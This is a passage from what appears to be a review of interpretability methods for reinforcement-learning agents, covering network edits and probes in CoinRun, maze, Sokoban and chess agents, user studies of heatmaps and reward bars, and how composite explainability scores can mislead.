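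This helped them diagnose mistakes. In one level, an enemy briefly blocked a buzzsaw from view, and the agent, which could not remember it, drifted too far in mid-air and hit it. In another, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. A pixel heatmap might have highlighted the shape but could not have shown that the network was treating it as a coin.

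To test the names, the team removed features from the network. If v is the direction of a feature, multiplying the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

makes that layer ignore any activity along v. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that it failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
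| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit is strong evidence, because one kind of failure became 34 times as common while the others did not increase. It also connects the critic to the actor, because the team found the feature by explaining the value estimate, and removing it changed how the agent moved.

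The agent failed far more often when the buzzsaws were invisible than after the edit, so the network must have other ways to detect them. The enemy edit was less precise, as collisions with enemies moving right also became eight times as common. The team points out that enemies can turn round, which may explain the increase, but the edit could also have damaged the recognition of enemies in general.

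### Redirecting a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the network that tracks the cheese. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels by eye and picked 11 that were active where the cheese was.

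They then replaced these channels' activity with their activity from another maze, and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

A second measurement, across every free square of 30 mazes, was less clear. The table shows the average change in the action probabilities.

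| Channels replaced | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze is random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 chosen channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The chosen channels had more effect than random ones, and only their effect depended on where the cheese was. But more than half of that effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so the chosen channels must also carry other information that the agent uses.

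In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed just one of the 32,768 numbers at this point in the network. When they set it to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number. They measured this effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the moves on the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, which suggests that the network has other ways to track it. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

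They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, so the vector does not adjust cheese-seeking in both directions.

Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. They describe the channels as representing a goal, but channels that only registered the cheese's location would produce the same result. The edits do show that the agent uses this information to choose where to go. No one could have predicted from a heatmap marking the cheese that the agent would walk to an empty corridor if the same signal appeared there.

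### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine DRC agents, whose three recurrent layers run three times before each move. Each square of the board has its own activations. The agents have no built-in model of the game, so whether they plan is an interesting question.

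In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from which direction the agent would next enter each square and in which direction it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. Each probe received only the 32 activations of one layer at that square. Because a probe might compute the answer from the board itself, the team also trained probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse.

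The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the arrows matched its later moves more closely, although nothing on the board had changed.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built two sets of levels, in which each level had a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent itself in one set and for a box it could push in the other. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

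| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Disturbing the network with random vectors sent the agent the long way in almost a third of cases, so without this control a success rate of 56% would look like stronger evidence than it is. The results for layer 3 are convincing, though each set of 200 levels contained only 25 designs, each in eight orientations.

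A heatmap of the same position could highlight a box and a target, but with only one number per square, it could not show which box the agent will push to which target, or whether it will go down or right first.

### Predictive probes that barely steer

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on hard levels and compared each probe's ability to predict with its ability to steer. They measured prediction by the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

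| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful interventions, average | Successful interventions, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure is generous because it counts a success if the agent accepts any of the three alternative directions. Even by this measure, three of the probes could predict to some extent what would happen but could do little to change it.

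Differences between the experiments may explain why the result for the agent's direction seems to contradict the success rates of over 90% in the hand-built levels. Bush and colleagues edited whole routes in levels where a good alternative existed. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in levels where another move could be disastrous. They note that the activations for the rest of the board still contained the old plan, and that when the editing stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

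In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the group inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand instead of using probes, and found that 59 held parts of planned routes. For instance, one channel is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. To test this finding, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. This keeps the activity closer to normal than setting it to zero would.

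| Channels erased | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row is the important control, since it rules out the possibility that the path channels mattered more only because there were more of them.

Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than intervening with the box probe. Directly editing the agent channels changed the move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. The group concludes that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent channels still scored lower than the box channels because they affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Channels that hold the next action scored over 98%, but this reveals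 little about planning because they lie just before the output.

The group also traced how the weights build a plan. Some filters extend a route forwards from a box, and others extend it backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a route and erases it. If two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent, which was trained on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 board, a result they could not have predicted from a heatmap.

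Researchers still disagree about whether the agent searches, meaning that it compares several plans by their expected results. Bush and colleagues think it does, because the arrows sometimes trace an unworkable route and then change. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it does not, because they found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan. Their later work is closer to the search view, since the strength of a route's activity works somewhat like a value. There is much stronger evidence that the agent has a plan and acts on it.

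### Future moves in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, with the search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

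They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, white moves a knight to g6, black has to capture it with a pawn, and white mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect its choice of the knight's move. They tested this with activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
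2. Run Leela on the changed position and store its activity.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activity of one square in one layer with the stored version.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall. For a move with probability p, the log odds are log(p / (1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next piece would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares, excluding the square that had been changed and the destination of the immediate move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

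A heatmap made by removing pieces, as Puri and colleagues did for chess, could miss this completely, because the square where a piece will land is often empty and there is nothing to remove.

The researchers also found an attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, that passes information from the future move's square to the immediate move's square. They set the attention weight connecting these two squares to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together. This attention weight helps to explain the decision, but the evidence comes from the effect of removing it rather than from its size.

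Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Blocking information from the future square in the heads for the right type of piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking it in heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to later moves. A probe found some information about the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but its accuracy was low. The head in layer 12 was important in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, but much less so in others. Probes could also detect the opponent's replies, but patching found no significant direct effect of this information. The network may use it in a way that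 patching one square at a time cannot detect, or may not use it at all. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### A correct calculation that the network overrides

Even a mechanism that affects the output may not determine it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the chess network Leela would output if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move was the one read off at an intermediate layer but not the final output. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it output.

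The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these puzzles. Patching gave similar results, and a probe could decode the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy. In one position, removing the single attention weight between the two squares reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead contributed to that probability, but the network played a different move, so someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong one.

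Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves over sacrifices. They used ordinary positions to compute a vector that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it at a late layer. This recovered 71.7% of the overridden solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129, and random vectors did much worse.

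This supports their explanation, with two reservations. The push was half as long as the average activity at that layer, so the change was not subtle. With the push, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push did more than remove an override.

### Labour, scale and the choice of features

These methods take much more work than drawing a heatmap. Researchers picked out the cheese channels by eye and inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network, 21 of which still have no label. The Sokoban and maze networks are also small by current standards, with 1.29 million and 3.5 million weights respectively. Leela's network is larger, but Jenner and colleagues describe only some of the parts involved in look-ahead, not the full algorithm.

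Some networks may not contain features that people can name. The CoinRun team trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. Their ratings ranged from 70% to 96% with 100,000 levels and from 4% to 53% with 100. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. The team suggests that varied training encourages interpretable features. If so, these methods may work less well on Atari games, where the same few scenes recur.

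Interventions can also disturb more than intended. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits made the Sokoban agent act at random, while weak ones had no effect. A small effect can also be misleading, since Kadem and Zheng point out that later parts of a network may compensate for a part that has been removed.

Finally, a probe can test only for concepts that researchers have already thought of, such as the direction of a box. The findings also depend on which situations researchers choose to study. Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and they do not claim that Leela uses it in every position.

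## What people learn from the visualisations

Experiments on the game or the network can show whether an explanation is correct, but not whether anyone learns from it, so researchers run user studies. People may misread a faithful heatmap, or learn nothing from it that they could not have seen by watching the agent play.

Some of these studies measure simulatability, which is how well a person who has the explanation can predict what the agent will do. What matters is the gain:

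gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

To measure how much explanations help people predict an agent's moves, a study has to subtract the accuracy people reach without them. If a Pong agent moves towards the ball in 80% of states, anyone who knows the rules can be right about 80% of the time by always guessing that it will. People must also make each prediction before they see the explanation of that move. Otherwise, an arrow showing the agent's next move would let them predict it perfectly without explaining why the agent chose it.

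Other studies measure something else, and a good result on one measure does not imply a good result on another.

| Measure | Typical question | How people can do well without understanding the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will the agent do next? | They know how to play the game |
| Detecting a flaw | Which of these agents has the sounder strategy? | The flaw is obvious in the picture |
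| Solving a task | What is the best move here? | The explanation contains a hint |
| Description | How does the agent decide? | A sensible guess earns points |
| Trust and satisfaction | Would you rely on this agent? | The picture looks convincing |

### Spotting an agent that relies on hints

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents with a deliberate flaw for a test of this kind. In each of three Atari games, one agent learned to copy an expert's moves while hint pixels on the screen revealed those moves. A control agent had the same training, but its hint pixels were random, so it had to use the game itself. Both kinds of agent reached average scores at or above the human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Their blur maps, however, differed clearly in all three games.

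Thirty-one students judged which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. They watched a clip of each agent without maps, answered, and then watched the same clips again with maps.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Agent with useful hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Without the maps, 21 students thought the agent with useful hints relied mainly on the ball, but with the maps, 21 named the hint pixels.

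This is good evidence that maps can help non-experts, because the right answer was known in advance. No group watched the plain clips twice, so a second viewing may account for part of the improvement. It probably does not account for much, since students generally said they changed their minds because the agent was attending to "the green dots".

The flaw was easy to recognise, though, because hint pixels have no role in Breakout and a highlight on them immediately looks wrong. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the right agent. The flaw in the Pong agents that depended on the opponent's paddle is much harder to see, because a highlighted paddle looks reasonable.

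### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly good club level. Each puzzle came either without a map or with one of three kinds of map explaining Stockfish's move.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Blur-style score | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
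| Object score | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

Two of the three kinds of map made players worse at solving the puzzles. Puri and colleagues write that the object maps were marginally better than no map, but their figures show that players solved less than half as many puzzles with them as with no map. The blur-style maps made players slightly faster but much less accurate, so they would have seemed helpful if only time had been measured.

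The 40 players gave 600 answers. If these were spread evenly over the four conditions, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, or somewhat more if some players were much stronger than others. SARFA's advantage over no map is therefore probably real.

The advantage does not necessarily show that players learned how Stockfish chooses its moves. Stockfish's move was the solution to the puzzle, so a map of the pieces that support it is a hint, which could help players even if it taught them nothing about the program. A useful control would show players the pieces that strong human players had marked as important. Puri and colleagues collected such marks for another set of puzzles. If the human marks helped just as much, the benefit would come from directing attention to the right part of the board, not from explaining the program.

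### Predicting and describing an agent

Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on people who watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man. The participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just seen, explained why Ms. Pac-Man had moved as she did, and predicted her next move. They could match maps to clips, which is less demanding than predicting moves. This shows that the maps were legible, but people could also have matched maps that simply coloured in every ghost and pellet.

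A larger experiment by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared heatmaps with a different kind of explanation, reward bars. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each turn. It learned a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones, and added them up:

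Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Each bar shows one of the terms. If an attack is worth 120 points for damage to the enemy and −40 for harm to friends, a person can see why the agent prefers it to a safer attack worth 60. A heatmap cannot show this trade-off because it shows how important parts of the input are, not the gains and losses the agent expects.

The 124 participants were students who had never taken a course in AI. One group saw heatmaps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw the actual choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

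Only the group that saw both reward bars and heatmaps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for heatmaps was inconclusive (p = 0.086). Participants' success at predicting the agent's decisions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and there was no sign that any group got better with practice.

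Reward bars and heatmaps seem to have drawn participants' attention to different things. Eight participants noticed that the agent often wrongly predicted a penalty for harming friends when it attacked an enemy, and all eight had seen reward bars. Half of all participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would have seen them is about 1 in 250. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen heatmaps. This is much weaker evidence, because a split at least that favourable to heatmaps would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

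The instructions may also have shaped how people interpreted the maps. The researchers introduced the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages people to think they show where the agent is looking, when they measure sensitivity.

*Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) describes three user studies that added explanations of single decisions to HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which are short videos of an agent's most important moments. One study added heatmaps, another reward bars, and the third counterfactuals, which are altered screens that would make the agent act differently. The studies measured participants' understanding, satisfaction and appropriate trust, which means trusting an agent only as far as its ability justifies.

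The summaries helped participants understand the agents and trust them appropriately. Among explanations of single decisions, those built into the agent, such as reward bars, worked better than those computed afterwards, such as heatmaps. Participants' satisfaction remained low. Huber lists explanations of single decisions that foster appropriate trust as future work.

The comparison between reward bars and heatmaps is somewhat unfair because Huber presented the heatmaps as video and the other explanations as interactive images. Huber concluded that interactive presentation is more effective. A heatmap that changes many times a second is hard to read, so people might have learned more from the same heatmaps as still pictures.

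### Following a decision tree

Qian and Zhao used their version of SILVER to make surrogate policies and tested one of them, a decision tree that copies a Ms. Pac-Man agent. They recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In each of four trials, participants received a game state and the tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and a trust rating from 1 to 5.

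Accuracy in this test means agreement with the tree, not with the agent. The tree's questions are about unnamed features, so anyone who can compare two numbers can find the right answer without knowing what the features stand for.

How well people could predict the agent also depends on the tree's fidelity. If they read the tree correctly 95% of the time and the tree matches the agent in 70% of states, they will predict the agent's action in about 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of states, plus a few where a misreading happens to give the right action. A test of simulatability would compare people's answers with the agent's actions and include a group without the tree.

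The trust rating has a similar problem, because high trust is desirable only where the tree is right, and one overall rating cannot show whether people distinguished its good decisions from its bad ones.

### Agreement with what people consider important

Ji, Li and colleagues more recently studied whether an agent's explanations match human opinion. In *Learning to Explain*, presented in 2025, they trained an agent called Concept-PPO so that its attention weights would agree with labels people had put on game screens. They recruited 30 people online and asked them which objects matter most in Pong, Space Invaders and BattleZone. The participants then watched videos with explanations from four methods and named the objects that each agent seemed to focus on.

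Participants found the attention weights hard to read. For each of the four attention heads from Mott and colleagues' agent, 32% to 43% of participants could not tell what the head was attending to in Pong. No object received a majority of the answers for any head in any of the three games.

Ji and colleagues measured agreement between two sets of objects: those that more than half the participants considered important, and those that more than half thought the agent was focusing on. The score is the number of objects in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Concept-PPO scored 1 in Pong, 1 in Space Invaders and 0.67 in BattleZone. By the published percentages, plain gradient maps also scored 1 in Pong, but only 0.75 in Space Invaders and 0 in BattleZone.

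Most participants preferred Concept-PPO's explanations. This was to be expected, because the researchers had told them which objects this agent was trained to focus on, and had asked them to choose the explanation that best fitted their own opinion and linked regions to named objects. The gradient and blur maps do not name objects. These results concern the plausibility of the explanations. Training an agent to agree with people also makes agreement less useful as a check, because a mismatch no longer gives much warning.

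### Comparing agents with human gaze

Eye tracking measures human attention without relying on people's opinions. The Atari-HEAD dataset (R. Zhang and others, 2020) records both gameplay and eye movements from people playing Atari games. Nikulin and colleagues used it to evaluate several agents' attention maps. One of their measures, shuffled AUC, is the probability that a map gives a higher value to a place where the player looked in this frame than to a place where a player looked in some other frame. A score of 0.5 is chance level. Comparing with other frames prevents a map from scoring well just because people tend to look at the middle of the screen.

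The results for Seaquest show why such scores are hard to interpret:

| Agent | Game score | Agreement with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Nikulin and colleagues, coarse version | 2,440 | 0.453 |
| Region-sensitive agent | 1,670 | 0.629 |
| DAQN, an earlier attention design | 1,453 | 0.502 |
| Nikulin and colleagues, sharp version | 1,368 | 0.693 |

Agreement with human gaze was lowest for the best player and highest for the worst. Nikulin and colleagues conclude that all the models are better than random and that none is a clear winner, but the coarse version's result in Seaquest is below chance. On another of their measures, the sharp version was below chance in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. An agent, which receives the whole screen at once without eye movements, can evidently play well even when its map looks nothing like a person's gaze.

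Gaze is also an incomplete record of what people use. Someone playing Enduro looks far up the road but still knows from peripheral vision or memory where their own car is. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find the information behind human decisions without relying on gaze. They trained one network to hide most of the screen's features and another to predict the player's next action from the rest. The features left visible are those that help predict what people do. They repeated the procedure with recordings of agents.

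They then compared the maps from human play and the maps from agents with a model of where people had looked over the previous three seconds. A score of 1 means the selected places contain no more gaze than places chosen at random. Averaged over six games, the maps from human play scored 3.75 and the maps from agents 3.25, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.065). A blob in the middle of the screen scored 2.92 on average, and in Enduro it scored 5.05, higher than the 3.36 for the maps from human play. Much of the apparent similarity in attention may therefore come from a shared preference for the centre.

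Krauss and Yairi also trained new agents that received only part of the screen's features. On a scale where random play is 0 and an agent with all the features is 1, the results were as follows:

| Features the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 16% selected from human play | 1.10 |
| The 84% left over | 0.68 |
| The 16% where people were most likely to look | 0.52 |

The agents restricted to the places where people look did worst. The features selected from human play were enough for normal performance, and the small gain over 1 is not significant. However, the network that selects the features processes the whole screen, so its choice of places can carry information about what is hidden, as it did with the patches in Tang and colleagues' car race. The player also may not have noticed the features that predict an action.

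Comparing agents with people is still useful, because a mismatch can suggest which agents, and which moments, are worth investigating. Krauss and Yairi cite a 2021 study by S. S. Guo and others, which found that when agents failed, they were more likely to be neglecting areas that people watch. In another study, Greydanus and colleagues found that the maps of their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents showed little response to the ghosts, which any human player would watch. This led them to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero for being caught. The maps did not prove that the missing penalty caused the bad play.

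### Replacing participants with language models

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to make the predictions instead of a person. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this approach on text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They gave a language model examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and had it predict the classifier's decisions on new texts.

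The classifier was, by design, wrong on half of the new texts. A language model that ignored the classifier and always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Yet with only the task description and the names of the categories, the language model scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little to that score. To reach 0.7, the model must have made the same mistake as the classifier in at least 40% of the cases where the classifier was wrong.

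Good and bad explanations could also get the same score. In a task with short biographies, one method associated the category "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another treated words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712. Poché and colleagues suggest that the language model mostly solved the classification task itself and made little use of the explanations, although they have not proved this.

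Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0" makes the language model learn what each label means from the examples and explanations, but this remedy also rewards explanations that give the names away. Poché and colleagues added a mock explanation that only named the category the classifier had chosen. It outperformed every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

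The language models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so more capable ones may behave differently. But the problem would be easy to reproduce with games, because a person or language model that knows the rules of Ms. Pac-Man can predict that the agent will run from a ghost without using the heatmap. Poché and colleagues recommend including many cases where the classifier is wrong. For agents, the equivalent is to test predictions in states where the agent does something a sensible player would not, such as missing an easy ball in Pong because the opponent has stopped moving.

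## How composite interpretability scores are built and what they measure

A composite interpretability score is a formula that combines several measurements of an explanation or a policy into one number. It is cheaper than a user study or a language model, and it always gives the same result for the same measurements. Designers usually choose the components, put them on a common scale, weight them and add them up. The choices made at each step can change which agent scores highest.

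### A score for attention maps

A fully specified example comes from mobile networks. In *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*, Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues (2026) trained agents to divide a network's power, bandwidth and computing capacity among three kinds of traffic. One kind consists of messages that must arrive within a millisecond. In each state, an attention layer gives a weight αᵢ to each of the d features that describe the network, such as the length of a queue. The explainability score is

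E = 0.3 · sparsity + 0.3 · consistency + 0.4 · faithfulness

- Sparsity is 1 − H/log d, where H = −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ is the entropy of the weights. It is 1 if one feature gets all the weight and 0 if every feature gets the same.
- Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the attention weights in pairs of similar states. For two lists of weights α and β, this is α · β / (‖α‖ ‖β‖), which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions.
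- Faithfulness is the correlation between the attention weights and the sizes of the derivatives of total utility with respect to each feature. Total utility combines service quality, efficiency and fairness.

Each component has a rationale. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) note in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* that sparsity measures assume people learn more from an explanation with fewer parts, because it takes less mental effort. They add that an explanation is suspect if a tiny change in the input changes it greatly. Fatehi and colleagues deliberately gave faithfulness the largest weight but did not test how other weights would change their results.

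### How an uninformative map can win

Two hypothetical agents each receive four features. Agent A gives them attention weights of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) in every state. If the derivatives have sizes (2, 1, 2, 3), the favoured feature's derivative equals the mean, so the correlation between weights and derivatives is 0. Agent B typically uses weights of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Its weights vary somewhat between similar states and correlate fairly well with the derivatives.

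| Agent | Sparsity | Consistency | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Agent A's map never changes, so an operator can learn nothing from it about any particular decision. It still gets the top composite score, because a map that is bright only in one fixed place does very well on two of the three components.

Whether Agent A scores higher depends on the weights, because its lead is 0.80 times the weight on sparsity, plus 0.20 times the weight on consistency, minus 0.70 times the weight on faithfulness.

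| Weights (sparsity, consistency, faithfulness) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| One third each | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

If sparsity and consistency keep equal weights, agent B scores higher once the weight on faithfulness exceeds about 0.42, and it is hard to justify a weight of 0.40 over one of 0.42. Moving 0.05 of the weight from sparsity to consistency also reverses the ranking.

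Changing the formula for sparsity can also change the order, even if the weights stay the same. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for text models, uses two other formulas. One is the share of scores that reach a threshold of 0.1, where a low share means a sparse explanation. The other is the Gini index, a measure of inequality. The table applies both formulas to the two agents, with the share subtracted from 1 so that a higher value means a sparser explanation.

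| Formula for sparsity | Sparsity, A | Sparsity, B | Total, A | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus normalised entropy | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.564 | 0.543 |
| One minus the share of weights at or above 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.520 |
| Gini index | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.516 | 0.595 |

All three formulas rate agent A as sparser, but only the Gini index makes the gap small enough for agent B to get the higher composite score. Readers therefore cannot tell which agent would score higher if they know only that sparsity makes up 30% of the score.

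### Scaling and adding

The components must be on comparable scales before they are added. Sparsity runs from 0 to 1, but a correlation runs from −1 to 1. A common fix is to add 1 to the correlation and divide by 2. This gives agent A a faithfulness of 0.5 and agent B 0.85, and increases agent A's lead in the composite score from 0.02 to 0.16. The lead grows because rescaling halves the difference in faithfulness between the agents, which has the same effect on their ranking as halving the weight of faithfulness.

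Another method, min–max scaling, sets the worst model in a comparison to 0 and the best to 1. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses it for text models, with the score

α · accuracy + (1 − α) · explainability

where accuracy is the F1 score and explainability is the average of four masking measures. The paper gives this formula in full and uses three values of α (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), so readers can see how much the result depends on the weights. However, min–max scaling makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model X scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.5 on explainability, model Y scores 0.8 and 0.6, and both measures have equal weight.

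| Third model in the comparison | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.5, explainability 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy 0.7, explainability 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Models X and Y have not changed, but replacing the third model reverses their order.

Adding components also lets a high score on one component offset a complete failure on another, which is how agent A wins with a faithfulness of 0. Fatehi and colleagues avoid this problem elsewhere in the same paper by multiplying their measures of service quality, so that missing any one target badly pulls the product towards zero. A weighted geometric mean would do the same for explanations. With the original weights, agent A would get 0 and agent B about 0.38. This works only if no component is negative, so one would have to decide how to handle negative correlations.

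The same paper compares methods by the area they cover on a radar chart with one axis for each of six measures. That area depends on the order of the axes. A method that scores 1 on three measures and 0.2 on the other three covers 41% of the chart when the high scores are adjacent, but 20% when high and low scores alternate.

### What sparsity and consistency leave out

An entropy-based sparsity score depends on the sizes of the attention weights but not on which features they belong to. A Breakout agent that gives 60% of its attention to the bricks and 40% to the ball would get the same score as one that does the reverse. Yet when Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, only the agents whose maps favoured the bricks failed, so the score leaves out the information that predicted this failure.

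Networks with different designs are also hard to compare, because the result depends on the number of cells in the attention grid. The table shows the sparsity of attention spread evenly over part of the screen for the 49-cell grid of region-sensitive Rainbow and the 540-cell grid of Mott and colleagues' agent.

| Attention covers | 49 cells | 540 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Five cells | 0.59 | 0.74 |
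| A tenth of the screen | 0.59 | 0.37 |

When two agents have attention grids of different resolution, the one with the finer grid gets a higher sparsity score if both attend to the same number of cells, but a lower score if both attend to the same share of the screen. For agents with several attention heads, evaluators must also choose whether to average the heads' sparsity scores or calculate the sparsity of their average map. If four heads each put all their weight on a different cell of the 540-cell grid, the first method gives 1 and the second gives 0.78. Agents without an attention layer have no attention sparsity score.

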